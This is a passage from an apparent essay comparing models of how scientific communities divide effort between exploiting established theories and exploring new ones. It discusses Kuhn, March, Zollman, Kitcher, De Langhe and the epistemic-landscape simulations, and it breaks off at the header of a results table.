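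Zollman compared networks of three to ten people and found that sharing more results made groups faster but less reliable. In a batch of 1,000 patients, luck typically moves the number of successes up or down by about 16, while the better treatment produces only one more success on average. Bad luck can therefore easily make the new, better treatment look worse. If everyone sees those results, everyone may abandon it at once. If the doctors form a ring in which each sees only two colleagues' results, some will probably keep using the new treatment and produce the evidence that eventually persuades the others. Bad luck has the same effect here as an early mistake in March's code. In a second paper, in 2010, Zollman found that strong initial opinions can also protect a group, because stubborn people keep testing a treatment that others have given up.

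Other philosophers took this to suggest that scientists might sometimes do better to know less about one another's work. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far the result extends. They compared rings with fully connected groups, running the simulation at least 10,000 times at each setting. With ten people and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it was gone at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. In groups of 100, with Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected groups reached the right answer 99.12% of the time. The rings always reached it, a gain of less than one percentage point, but took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

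Sharing less therefore helps only when the problem is hard for the group because there are few researchers, little data per round and options that are almost equally good. Some real fields may be like that, but the model is too simple to show which ones. In a preprint of the paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation". In the published version, they conclude only that we should be less confident that the effect is common. That seems fair, since they never found a setting of Zollman's model in which the fully connected group was more reliable.

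A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which scientists sometimes try the option that currently looks worse, does produce a reversal. The ring earned more on average when scientists rarely did this, but the fully connected group earned more when they did it often. Rodan's results on turnover follow the same pattern, in which spreading knowledge quickly is harmful if it eliminates all variety but useful if something else maintains variety.

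This also suggests better remedies than withholding results from scientists. Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that it would be strange to restrict data sharing in the fields where good data are scarce. A field could instead require stronger evidence before anyone drops an option, or make sure some researchers keep testing the less popular one. Everyone could then see all the results, and evidence on both options would keep coming in.

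## Kuhn's case for tradition, and how closely it matches exploitation

Zollman's doctors do best when some of them keep using a treatment even when the latest results are against it. In his 1959 talk, Kuhn recommended something similar for science as a whole. He argued that scientists should keep trusting their tradition even though some of their results conflict with it, and that this trust eventually leads them to a better tradition.

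### Puzzles and the confidence to attempt them

Kuhn started from scientists' everyday work. Most scientists bring theory and measurement into closer agreement, collect the data needed to apply a theory, or extend the theory to cases it ought to cover. They usually know roughly what the answer will look like, and the hard part is getting it. Kuhn therefore called the typical researcher "not an innovator but a solver of puzzles". When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

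Kuhn argued that people attempt hard puzzles of this kind only if they are sure a solution exists. Someone stuck on a crossword for an hour carries on because they know the person who set it had answers in mind. If the clues might be random, stopping would be sensible. Nobody set the puzzles of science, so scientists need some other reason for confidence, and Kuhn thought only their current theory could give them one.

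One of Kuhn's examples is the discovery of Neptune. In Newton's theory the planets attract one another, so each strays slightly from the ellipse it would follow if only the sun attracted it. Mathematicians spent decades learning to calculate these effects. Kuhn asked who would have done so without assuming that Newton's theory would account for the last details of what astronomers saw. When Uranus left its calculated path, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed the theory was right and an unknown planet was pulling on it. He worked out where the planet had to be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, suspected that the law of gravity might not hold exactly so far from the sun, a view that gave astronomers less reason to look for a planet.

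Kuhn probably overstated the need for certainty. Mathematicians spend years on conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people sometimes take on a hard problem because the reward is large enough to justify the risk. But his argument requires only that people put more work into a hard problem when they are more confident it has a solution.

Trust in a theory also helps scientists decide what to ignore. Kuhn pointed out that theory and measurement never agree exactly, and that every project turns up odd results nobody can explain. Any of them might be the first sign of a major discovery. But if each project turns up five, and investigating each of those turns up five more, a scientist who follows them all will never finish the first project. Scientists dismiss most discrepancies as trivial, usually with no grounds except their faith in the current theory.

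Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, describes how Lord Rayleigh, a respected physicist, published some simple experiments in 1947 in which hydrogen atoms seemed to transfer up to a hundred electron volts to a metal wire when they struck it. Polanyi thought that this, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault in the experiments, but none believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi judged that they had probably missed nothing by ignoring it. He accepted that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong and can hold back original work for a time, but thought that science had to take this risk to keep out cranks and frauds.

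In the last step of his argument, Kuhn claims that committed scientists are the ones who find the faults worth pursuing. A discrepancy deserves attention if it clearly conflicts with a central part of the theory and survives repeated attempts to explain it away. To recognize one, scientists have to know exactly what the theory predicts. If the ten chemists can predict a yield of 10 grams to within 1%, they will know something is wrong when they get 9.6 grams, but they would learn nothing from that result if they could only predict a yield between 8 and 12 grams.

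Mercury's orbit is an example. It slowly turns, by about 574 arcseconds per century. Astronomers calculated that the pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these, which leaves 43, or roughly one eighty-fourth of a degree. Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859, although his figure was a little lower, and again proposed an unknown planet, but this time nobody found one. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the remaining 43 arcseconds with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. Only people who trusted Newton's theory enough to calculate everything else could have known that this small amount was left over.

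The case of Mercury supports a weaker conclusion than Kuhn's, though. Einstein wanted a new theory of gravity mainly because Newton's conflicted with special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit gave him an excellent test of the new theory, but it had not led most physicists to look for one, and they had carried on for over fifty years without an explanation. Careful work within a tradition can therefore produce evidence against it long before anyone makes much use of that evidence.

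### Optics before and after Newton

Kuhn also drew a comparison with the history of physical optics, the study of what light is. From antiquity until the late seventeenth century, its students had no common tradition. Some thought light consisted of particles coming from objects, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye itself sent something out. Newcomers met all these views, each with some good evidence behind it, and had to weigh that evidence. Kuhn conceded that this was a better way to produce flexible, unprejudiced scientists, but added that the field made very little progress during this period.

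After Newton, textbooks taught students one theory of light at a time. In the eighteenth century they taught that light consists of particles, in the nineteenth waves, and in the twentieth photons, which behave partly like each. Kuhn stressed that physicists changed their minds about light twice in 250 years while giving their students a rigid education. He thought that most sciences had been through a period without agreement, as the study of light had before Newton. That period ended in the eighteenth century for electricity, chemistry and the study of heat, and only in the nineteenth for geology.

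Kuhn (1962), *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, gives an example from electricity that helps explain why research without a tradition might go slowly. Eighteenth-century experimenters measured electrical attraction with a pan balance, but their results were neither consistent nor simple. Nobody could use these results to improve a theory, so they stayed isolated facts. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb and his contemporaries later had a theory from which they could work out what a useful measurement would look like.

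The comparison leaves it unclear whether agreement causes progress. People may have agreed about light because Newton had already made such impressive progress with it. Agreement may also have slowed progress by keeping people from working on other theories. Christiaan Huygens published a wave theory of light in 1690, but it had few followers in Britain for most of the following century. When Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel later took up the idea of waves, they transformed the subject.

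Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, recounts that the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought the history of science has been, and should be, a competition between rival research programs, and that "the sooner the competition starts, the better for progress". Viola contrasts this with Kuhn's view that normal research requires one tradition to dominate at a time, but notes that Kuhn also valued change over longer periods. For organizations, the question is whether a group should keep working on a second approach before it has found anything seriously wrong with the first. Kuhn's examples show that a group can discover a great deal with only one approach, but they don't show that adding a second would have led to fewer discoveries.

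### Whether tradition and innovation compete

Normal research fits March's definition of exploitation well, though its rewards are less predictable than those March had in mind. A scientist can spend years on a puzzle and fail, or see someone else solve it first. Because scientists trust the theory, they are confident that a solution exists, but they can't be sure they will be the ones to find it.

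Exploration and revolution match less well. Exploration is a kind of effort that an organization can decide to increase, whereas a revolution, in Kuhn's sense, is an outcome that very few scientists set out to cause. Le Verrier was exploiting Newton's theory when he calculated Mercury's orbit. An organization could copy his effort, but it couldn't decide in advance that it would end in a revolution.

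In any given month, calculating orbits within Newton's theory takes time away from work on a new theory of gravity, as March would expect. Over a century, however, the calculations supplied a test that helped the new theory replace Newton's. If Kuhn is right, a field that moved everyone from calculation to speculation would eventually have fewer successful revolutions, because its members would have little precise evidence to guide or persuade them.

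In March's competency trap, practice with the old method makes leaving it less attractive, whereas in Kuhn's account practice within the tradition eventually gives people a reason to leave. The difference comes from what people compare their results with. The chemists who reached full skill at the old route made 10 grams each month, exactly as they expected, so their results gave them no sign that another route would yield 20. Newton's astronomers compared observations with a theory that implied a definite answer, so the better they got at their work, the smaller the error they could detect.

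Exploitation therefore reveals its own limits only when people have precise expectations that can turn out to be false. A company that measures its output against last year's may never notice a better method, however carefully it measures. One that can calculate what its process ought to yield, and takes shortfalls seriously, is more like the astronomers. Even then, it discovers only faults in its present process, which may perform exactly as calculated and still be much worse than one nobody has tried.

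Finding a fault in a theory also does not provide a replacement. Once physicists suspected that Newton's theory was wrong, someone still had to stop refining it and develop another, and the two activities then competed for time as usual. Kuhn's argument describes where good reasons for exploring come from, but people who already have such reasons still face the trade-off.

### Rigid training and slow socialization

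March and Kuhn seem to disagree most sharply about training. In March's simulation, an organization with a stable membership learns most when its members are slow to adopt the official beliefs. Kuhn thought science students adopt their field's beliefs quickly and thoroughly, with very good results.

Kuhn described science education as unlike education in any other creative field. Students of art or philosophy study conflicting original works, while science students learn almost entirely from textbooks until they are nearly ready to do their own research. They don't usually read the classics of their field, where they would meet problems and standards that the profession has since abandoned. The textbook presents model solutions, and students then solve similar problems on paper or in the laboratory. Kuhn admitted that this is a dogmatic initiation into a tradition that students are not equipped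 to evaluate, but he thought it had worked.

The disagreement comes partly from where new information enters. Nobody in March's model observes reality, so learning stops once everyone agrees, whereas Kuhn's scientists can all agree and still be surprised by an experiment. For example, the astronomers who shared Newton's theory did not need a dissenter to discover that Mercury was not where the theory predicted.

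The value of an untrained person's ideas also depends on how likely they are to be right. Each question in March's model has two possible answers, so a newcomer with random beliefs is right about a third of the questions, has no opinion on another third and is wrong about the rest. Such a person often has something to teach the organization. The variety that comes from ignorance is worth much less in a subject with many possible answers, nearly all of them wrong. Nobody finds the equations of general relativity by guessing at random, for example. In such a subject, an outsider usually has to learn the tradition before improving on it.

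The two accounts also differ in what training gives people. Members in March's model acquire only conclusions from the code. Physics students also acquire skills, such as setting up a calculation or judging whether an instrument is working, and can use many of these skills to challenge the theory they learned alongside them. Einstein criticized Newtonian physics using mathematics that he and his friends had learned in a conventional education.

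March's paper has a second model, of competitions in which only relative position matters, as when scientists race to publish a discovery first. Each competitor's performance varies around an average. Training usually raises the average and makes performance more reliable, but reliability can be a disadvantage when there are many rivals, because the winner will be someone who did exceptionally well.

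In an invented example, laboratories' results all follow the same bell curve until one laboratory changes its methods. The change lowers its average by half a standard deviation but makes its results one and a half times as spread out. Its chance of doing best falls from 50% to 39% against a single rival, but rises from 1% to about 2.7% against 99 rivals. March concluded that several independent projects may be more likely to produce a winner than one coordinated effort, even if they do worse on average.

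On this view, rigid training could make scientists better on average while reducing the number of great discoveries. March saw that this depends on whether people can do exceptionally well "without leaving the confines of conventional action", and he said that the answer is complicated. Kuhn would answer that in a mature science they often can. Le Verrier used only conventional methods to predict Neptune, and his prediction was one of the great achievements of nineteenth-century astronomy. If training makes extremely good results more common as well as eliminating poor ones, there is little conflict between reliability and discovery.

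Some of Kuhn's own evidence points the other way. He also noted in 1962 that the people who invent a new paradigm are nearly always very young or very new to the field, which is what March would predict if long membership makes people's beliefs too similar to the code. Polanyi's case doesn't clearly support March, because although his ignorance of current physics protected his theory from false objections, he lacked familiarity only with the latest opinion and knew enough science to construct the theory and test it. People who learn a field's methods thoroughly but pay less attention to its current opinions may get much of what Kuhn wanted from training without all of the uniformity March feared.

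A steady supply of graduates would not preserve variety by itself, because science students learn the tradition before they join the profession. They are the kind of recruits March warned about. Rodan found that organizations with many newcomers did best to train people quickly, but his newcomers, like March's, arrived with random beliefs. Any useful disagreement among graduates has to come from how they react when the tradition runs into trouble.

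### The scientist and the group

Kuhn addressed that difference in reactions in a qualifying footnote to the talk. Strictly speaking, he wrote, the professional group, rather than each scientist, must be both traditionalist and iconoclast. Some members can be more conservative and others more rebellious. He thought this eases the tension but doesn't remove it, because training, professional norms and the work itself pull every member in both directions to some extent.

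Kuhn developed the point in a 1970 postscript to his book. Science would stop if every scientist treated each discrepancy as a crisis or embraced each new theory a colleague proposed, but if nobody took such risks, there would be few or no revolutions. Scientists share values such as accuracy and simplicity but apply them differently, so when a discrepancy appears, a few start looking for alternatives while the rest carry on. *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities* (2012) ranks this among Kuhn's "profoundest arguments" and describes its neglect as regrettable.

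The footnote brings Kuhn much closer to March. A field in which 95 people refine the accepted theory while 5 try something else divides its effort between exploitation and exploration. The remaining difference is that Kuhn expected those 5 to have the same training as everyone else. He wanted them to differ in how much risk they would accept, whereas March's newcomers differ in what they believe. An organization that took Kuhn's advice might train all its staff in one method and then let the bolder ones abandon that method, and would not need to hire outsiders who had never learned it.

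Both versions of Kuhn's argument assume that people in a field can check one another's work. In *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024), a chapter in Wray's collection *Kuhn's The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at 60*, Hanne Andersen objects that Kuhn's assumptions held for individuals working within isolated disciplines, but do not necessarily hold now that so much science is collaborative and interdisciplinary. Andersen also examines how different ways of organizing a team affect the argument.

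Kuhn's method of finding faults relies on many people with the same training studying the same problems, so a team of people with different training could cause trouble for it. Suppose the ten chemists are replaced by a chemist, a biologist, a statistician and an engineer, who together study how a compound behaves in the body. No member can judge all the others' work, so each takes much of it on trust. If the result conflicts with what the team expected, the chemist may suspect the statistics and the statistician may suspect the samples. It is hard for any of them to say which tradition is in trouble, or whether one is.

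In response, the team's members could learn enough of one another's subjects to ask good questions, though this takes time away from research. The team could also include two people from each discipline, or send each part of the work to outside specialists, who can often judge a part even if nobody can judge the whole. Andersen's objection is therefore strongest for teams that combine several fields and have no such checks. It is weaker for a large collaboration of people with similar training, such as a hundred astronomers who share a telescope and a theory.

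### Who divides the effort

If a firm's managers think too few people are exploring, they can quickly move staff and money into exploration. Nobody can do that for astronomy, and Polanyi argued that nobody should. He compared scientists to people doing a huge jigsaw puzzle. They will finish soonest if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, everyone else can look for the next one it makes possible. If they all had to wait for instructions from one person at the center, the group would work no faster than that person could alone.

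A jigsaw suits mutual adjustment unusually well, however, because everyone can see at once whether a piece fits. The doctors in Zollman's model also adjust to one another's results, and they can all abandon the better treatment after a run of bad luck. Mutual adjustment helps researchers avoid duplicating work and follow up new results quickly, but it does not by itself ensure that anyone continues with an option that looks poor.

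Polanyi wanted funders to follow scientific opinion and move money from fields with little to offer to those that are growing. Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can judge the neighboring fields, and through these overlaps a shared standard extends from astronomy to medicine. In this system, effort goes where scientists collectively think it will do the most good, so a new approach that few of them respect will get little support, whoever awards the grants.

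Viola goes further and argues that scientific institutions influence how researchers divide themselves among rival methods. Switching methods is hard for a scientist who has spent years learning one, so the best time to change the division is when a field trains and hires new people. A university that appoints three specialists in one approach has made a decision that may last thirty years, even if the committee considered only the candidates' quality.

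In *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry*, Kaaronen (2018) argues that policy pushes science too far toward exploitation. Combining March's terms with Polanyi's account of science, Kaaronen blames cuts in basic research, assessments of social or economic impact, and grants for topics that funders have chosen in advance. The reasoning is close to March's, since all of these measures favor predictable, measurable results. The essay relies mainly on argument and on comparisons with ants and immune cells, so it offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure how far the balance has shifted.

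Scientific fields thus have many people with partial control and nobody with overall control. Firms are more like this than they first appear, because, as March pointed out, bonuses and targets determine much of the balance between exploration and exploitation without an explicit decision. The difference is clearest when something has to change. A chief executive who notices the problem can protect a small group from the rules that apply to everyone else. A funder can do this for some scientists, but another funder may be encouraging the opposite, and those scientists still need their colleagues to publish their papers and give them jobs.

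### Who decides what counts as success

In March's simulation, the members' opinions cannot change which answers are correct. Similarly, a real firm's managers may be proud of a product, but if too few people buy it, the firm will eventually have to change or close.

For Kuhn, members of a tradition decide for themselves which problems are worth solving and what a good solution looks like. In *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, a chapter of his 1962 book, he went further and wrote that the world a science student enters depends partly on the environment and partly on the tradition the student trained in. After a revolution, scientists have to learn to see some familiar situations differently. Lavoisier, for example, took one result as evidence against the accepted theory of burning, while Joseph Priestley took it as a puzzle the theory had solved. People who disagree in this way cannot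 settle the matter by counting correct answers, because they disagree about which answers are correct.

March's simulation is hard to apply to a scientific revolution because its code has to learn from the better-informed members. In a revolution, each side thinks it is better informed, and nobody outside the dispute knows enough to choose between them.

In Polanyi's less extreme account of professional standards, scientists judge work by its plausibility, scientific value, and originality. The first two encourage people to conform to accepted views, while the third encourages them to dissent. Polanyi believed that science teaches its orthodoxy so that newcomers can eventually make their own contact with reality and find independent grounds for opposing what they learned. If he was right, a tradition can contain some of the means for correcting its own standards, unlike a firm's profit target.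 But an unorthodox idea still has to seem plausible to people who accept the orthodox one.

The contrast between firms and fields is again partly one of degree. Adner and Levinthal's disk-drive makers judged small drives by the standards of their existing products, and for some time nothing outside the company forced them to reconsider. Scientists are not free to declare success whenever they like. The prediction of a planet could be confirmed only if astronomers in Berlin saw one near the predicted place. Firms and fields both judge new work by internal standards at first, and the important difference is how long they can do so before an outside test forces them to stop. A firm that is losing money may have a year or two, whereas a field whose members have secure funding and public respect may have decades.

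Independence from customers can let a tradition continue for too long, but it also lets its members work precisely enough to discover what is wrong with it. The discrepancy of 43 arcseconds in Mercury's orbit had no practical use, and a business that had to justify the expense each quarter would probably have stopped calculating long before finding it.

### Why Edison is a different case

Kuhn also limited his argument to basic science, which aims to understand nature, as opposed to applied science or invention. Basic scientists can choose problems because they think they can solve them, whereas in applied science somebody else's needs usually determine the problem, whether or not current theory helps. Kuhn wrote in 1962 that the most pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer, are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. Someone who works on such a problem cannot rely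 on a tradition for assurance that it has a solution, and may benefit from a broader and less rigid education than a physicist needs.

Kuhn's example was Thomas Edison. In the 1870s the electric arc lamp was far too bright for a living room, and according to Kuhn, scientists agreed that nobody could "subdivide" its light into many small lamps. Edison produced a practical light bulb anyway. Kuhn thought that a lack of scientific education had often been a great help in the history of technology. Edison had little respect for scientists, but he proposed sweeping scientific theories of his own. Kuhn suggested that Edison's personality, ideal for an inventor, might have prevented him from making a fundamental contribution to basic science.

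The restriction matters greatly to anyone applying Kuhn's argument to engineering. His case for commitment begins with the assurance that a problem has a solution within the tradition, but an engineer who has to build a cheaper battery has no such assurance about the type the company already makes. The case ends with a discrepancy that shows something is wrong with the theory. If the company's battery never becomes cheap enough, however, it may only be the wrong type for the purpose, and all the theories involved may be correct. Without these two parts of the argument, there is much less reason to think that loyalty to one method will eventually lead people to a better one, and more reason to worry about the competency trap.

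The ten chemists are in this position too. They want more of a compound and would accept a route they did not fully understand. Kuhn's talk gives them no reason to expect that ten more years of work on the old route would lead them to the new one.

Basic and applied work can overlap, though. *RIP*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a scheme by the political scientist Donald Stokes that sorts research by whether it is aimed at understanding and whether it is aimed at a practical result. Niels Bohr represents research aimed only at understanding, Edison research aimed only at practical results, and Louis Pasteur research aimed at both. Pasteur's studies of problems such as the spoiling of wine and beer helped to found microbiology. Stokes called work like this "use-inspired basic research". It begins with a practical need, as applied science does, but it can also produce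 the kind of theory on which Kuhn's argument depends.

How well an engineering group can predict its own results matters more than whether people call its work basic or applied. Aircraft designers can calculate the lift and drag of a new wing quite accurately, so if a test gives a different answer, they know they have misunderstood something. Thorough training in the accepted theory helps them notice the discrepancy. A group that works mainly by trial and error seldom gets such a clear signal. Its routine work may not show when a method has reached its limits, so it has to set aside some people to try other methods while the current one still seems to be doing well.

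## Models of science in which an old theory's exhaustion starts a new one

Most scientists choose their own problems, and each has good reason to pick the approach most likely to succeed. Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that sensible scientists can therefore make a bad choice collectively.

Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays. But only guesswork could have revealed the structure, so they have not found it. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* illustrates the problem with one approach that has a 70% chance of success and a rival that has a 30% chance. If everyone picks the better one, there is a 30% chance that nobody finds the answer.

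Splitting the community leaves fewer people on the better method, but this may barely lower that method's chance of success. In one of Kitcher's formulas, a method with prospects p succeeds with probability p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ) when n people work on it, where k measures how quickly extra people help. If k is 0.5 and ten chemists all work on the better method, their chance of success is just under 70%. Moving four of them to the other method lowers the better method's chance by only 3 percentage points and gives the other a 26% chance, so the total chance of success rises to 92%.

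None of the four would move if they cared only about using the method most likely to work. Kitcher pointed out that ambition could move them. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. A chemist working alone on the worse method then has a 12% chance of the prize, compared with 7% for each of ten on the better method. With these numbers, eight chemists settle on the better method and two on the worse, and their joint chance of success is 88%. That is slightly below the best possible chance but far above what they achieve if they ignore one another.

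Kitcher also considered cases where ambition does not help because a method yields almost nothing until a critical mass of people works on it. In a large community, one person who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so nobody leaves the popular one. Kitcher's remedy was to let the heads of laboratories move several people at once. In the earlier example of the ten chemists, this would mean sending a team large enough to get the new route running.

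### Credit and conformity

Science already has something like Kitcher's prize in the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and little or nothing to others who were close. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the rule as a way of dividing researchers efficiently among research programs. In his model, people tackle the easier and more interesting questions in a program first, so later contributions are worth less, which encourages newcomers to look elsewhere. But the rule also gives scientists little reason to check one another's work. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Strevens's defense assumes published findings would hold up if someone repeated the research.

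Conformity can discourage scientists from switching to a new theory. In *A formal model of theory choice in science* (Brock and Durlauf, 1999), scientists choose between two theories based partly on the evidence and partly on what they expect their colleagues to choose. The average choice m ranges from −1, when everyone holds the worse theory, to 1, when everyone holds the better one. It settles where m = tanh(βh + βJm), where h is the better theory's advantage in evidence, J is the strength of conformity, and β is larger when scientists' private judgments are more alike.

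If βJ is 1.5 and βh is 0.1, the community can settle with about 95% of scientists on the better theory or about 90% on the worse one, depending on where it starts. If the evidence becomes a little more than twice as strong, a community settled on the worse theory moves to the better one. Conformity can keep a field on a worse theory, as practice does in the competency trap, but only while the evidence is fairly weak. Brock and Durlauf also found that conformity can speed up agreement on the better theory once scientists start to switch.

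### How work on a theory uses it up

All three of these models start with a fixed list of theories, so they cannot show where a new one comes from. De Langhe's model, in *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, allows scientists to found new theories. It combines the benefit of having colleagues with Strevens's idea that good problems run out. The expected value of contributing to a theory is

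(A + 1)^α / (P + 1)

where A is the number of scientists now working on the theory and P is the number of contributions people have ever made to it. The top of the fraction grows with A because a larger group can specialize in narrower problems and build special tools. The exponent α sets how much they gain from this. The bottom grows with P because each contribution leaves less to discover. A theory that does not exist yet has no adopters and no contributions, so founding one is always worth 1.

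Suppose ten scientists work on a single theory and each makes one contribution per round. After t rounds, P is 10t, and the next contribution is worth 11^α / (10t + 1).

| Rounds completed | Value if α = 2 | Value if α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 1.001 |
| 41 | 0.29 | 0.98 |

When α is 2, the value falls below 1 after 13 rounds, and founding a new theory becomes the better choice. When α is 2.5, this takes 41 rounds. Specialization therefore keeps people on a theory for longer before it is exhausted.

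De Langhe divides a theory's life into growth, stagnation and decline. During growth, new adopters raise the theory's value faster than their contributions use it up. If ten scientists join one at a time and α is 2.5, the value rises from 2.8 after the first round to 7.2 after the tenth. Stagnation begins when there is nobody left to recruit. The value then falls every round, but the theory still offers more than a new one would. Decline begins after 45 rounds, when the value drops below 1. Each scientist who then leaves makes the old theory less attractive to those who remain and the new theory more attractive to join.

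This model differs most from the competency trap in its denominator. In De Langhe's formula, past work makes the next contribution less valuable, whereas in the competency trap, past work on a method makes the next piece of work more productive. Both effects can be real, and which one matters more depends largely on what people are rewarded for. A customer will pay as much for the thousandth gram of a compound as for the first, so skill keeps adding to the chemists' output. A journal has little use for a second report of the same discovery. The priority rule may therefore protect scientists from the competency trap that manufacturers fall into, at least when scientists can tell that a subject is nearly exhausted.

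### Leaving before the old theory is worthless

Each scientist in the model picks a theory at random, with probabilities proportional to the theories' values, so a scientist does not always pick the most valuable one. When α is 2, the old theory is worth 11 after the first round and a new one is worth 1, so each of the ten scientists has a 1 in 12 chance of founding a theory in the second round. There is a 58% chance that at least one does.

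De Langhe's formula gives people who leave during stagnation better prospects than he suggests. He describes them as tilting at windmills, since they have little to offer anyone who might join them. But when α is 2 and a founder has made one contribution to a new theory, the next contribution to it is worth 2²/2, or 2. If one of the ten leaves in the sixth round, the old theory has nine adopters and 59 contributions, so the next contribution to it is worth 100/60, or about 1.7. The new theory is therefore the better one to join long before the thirteenth round.

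The difference is much greater in a large community. If 1,000 scientists all held one theory and α were 2.5, its value would stay above 1 for about 31,700 rounds. Suppose instead that one of them founds a new theory after 100 rounds, when the old one is still worth more than 300. On average, about 9 people will choose the new theory in the first round after that, about 85 in the second, and nearly three-quarters of the community in the third. The new theory has so few past contributions that each recruit raises its value sharply. An old theory can therefore collapse before it is exhausted, once its value has fallen enough for a small group with a new theory to attract a few followers.

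### Why a changing share of explorers does better

De Langhe also compared this arrangement with communities that kept a fixed share of explorers, from none to all. He simulated 1,000 scientists for 100 rounds with α at 2.5 and added up the value of their contributions. The community whose share could change did better than every community with a fixed share. A community with no explorers did well at first but then used up its theory. When everyone explored, there was always something new to work on, but there were as many theories as scientists, so nobody gained from specialization.

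Communities with a fixed, intermediate share of explorers did better than those at either extreme, but they still had the wrong number of explorers much of the time. If a tenth of a community always explores, those people would contribute more by working on the main theory while it is young, and they may be too few once it is nearly exhausted. In the adaptive community, the number of explorers rises as the old theory loses value and falls again when a new one starts to grow.

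When α is small, a community does better if everyone explores, because colleagues add too little to make up for the problems they use up. If α is 1, for instance, a theory with ten scientists working on it is worth 11/11, or 1, after one round and 11/21, or about 0.5, after two. A scientist who founds a new theory every round gets 1 each time.

De Langhe suggested that this might explain why fields without textbooks, standard methods or specialized tools are structured differently from fields with them. Kuhn thought that the lack of agreement in optics before Newton slowed the subject down, but on De Langhe's account it could have been reasonable if there was little to gain from collaboration. However, the model treats α as a constant set by the available technology. In a real field, people may have to agree on a theory before anyone writes the textbooks and builds the instruments that make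 specialization worthwhile. A field could then be stuck with a small α because everyone is exploring, which the model cannot represent.

The contest also somewhat favors the adaptive community, whose members choose theories by the same quantity that decides the score and know its exact value. Fixed explorers ignore that quantity. Real scientists often learn that a subject is exhausted only after working on it for years. A standing minority of explorers might then do better, because it would not depend on anyone noticing the exhaustion in time.

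### What the formula takes for granted

De Langhe showed that no theory in the model can dominate forever, however large the community or the gains from specialization. The number of adopters cannot exceed the number of scientists, so the top of the formula's fraction has a ceiling, while the bottom grows for as long as anyone works on the theory. The value must eventually fall below 1. De Langhe called the result extremely robust, and mathematically it is, but it cannot be evidence that real theories run out, because it would hold for any formula in which gains have a limit and exhaustion has none.

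Some theories probably never become exhausted, or do so very slowly. Work on a theory can open up new problems, and better instruments can make old problems worth studying again. If the formula included either effect, past contributions could raise a theory's value for a time, and the cycle might become much longer or stop. *Research cycles* (Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, 2010) presents a different model, which also suggests that cycles are not inevitable. In it, researchers want recognition from other researchers and divide their effort between improving existing fields and inventing new ones. Periods of innovation and exploitation alternate under some conditions, but under others researchers keep inventing fields and the system settles into a steady state.

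A more serious limitation is that the theories in De Langhe's model do not differ in truth, or even in promise. Two theories with the same number of adopters and past contributions are always equally valuable, so a community would leave a correct theory as readily as a false one and could replace a good theory with a bad one. Founding a theory also takes one scientist only one round, although Einstein needed years to develop general relativity.

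De Langhe's scientists leave a theory because too little worthwhile work remains, whereas Kuhn's leave because they have found faults in it. Astronomers still had plenty to calculate with Newton's theory when Einstein replaced it, so Kuhn's explanation fits that case better. De Langhe's may better explain the many smaller moves in which researchers leave a topic because others have already answered its best questions, even though nobody thinks it is mistaken.

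### Searching a landscape

Other philosophers have represented differences in promise by placing approaches on a map. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) maps one research topic. Each of the map's 10,201 squares is an approach, a particular combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory, and similar approaches lie close together. The height of a square represents the importance of what a scientist can learn there. Most of the map is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. Scientists start on the flat ground and see only nearby squares.

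Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. Independent scientists ignore everyone else and try to climb. Followers prefer squares that others have visited and found valuable, while mavericks prefer squares that nobody has visited. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, in 80 rounds on average. No group of ten followers found both. A community of 400 mavericks visited 90% of the valuable squares within 200 rounds, whereas 400 followers had reached only 17% after 1,000.

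Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the result from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks had led followers to better ground, and they recommended a mixture of many followers and a few mavericks. But a community of only mavericks did better in their simulations. They preferred the mixture because they assumed that mavericks cost more, since mavericks can borrow fewer techniques and less equipment from their neighbors. The model contains no costs, so it does not show how much more expensive a maverick would have to be for the mixture to be the better choice.

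Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, became suspicious when scientists who wandered at random over flat ground, and climbed whenever they reached a hill, did far better than the independent scientists. Ten wanderers typically found both peaks in 141 rounds, while the original independent scientists had needed 2,553. The program had two mistakes. Independent scientists on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Followers were supposed to move to a visited square only if it was better than their own, but they could also move to an equally good one. A lone follower on flat ground would therefore repeatedly step forward and then back to the equally worthless square it had just left.

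Correcting these mistakes changed the ranking.

| Search rule | Groups of 10 that found both peaks, original | Groups of 10 that found both peaks, corrected | Valuable squares visited by 200 scientists in 200 rounds, corrected |
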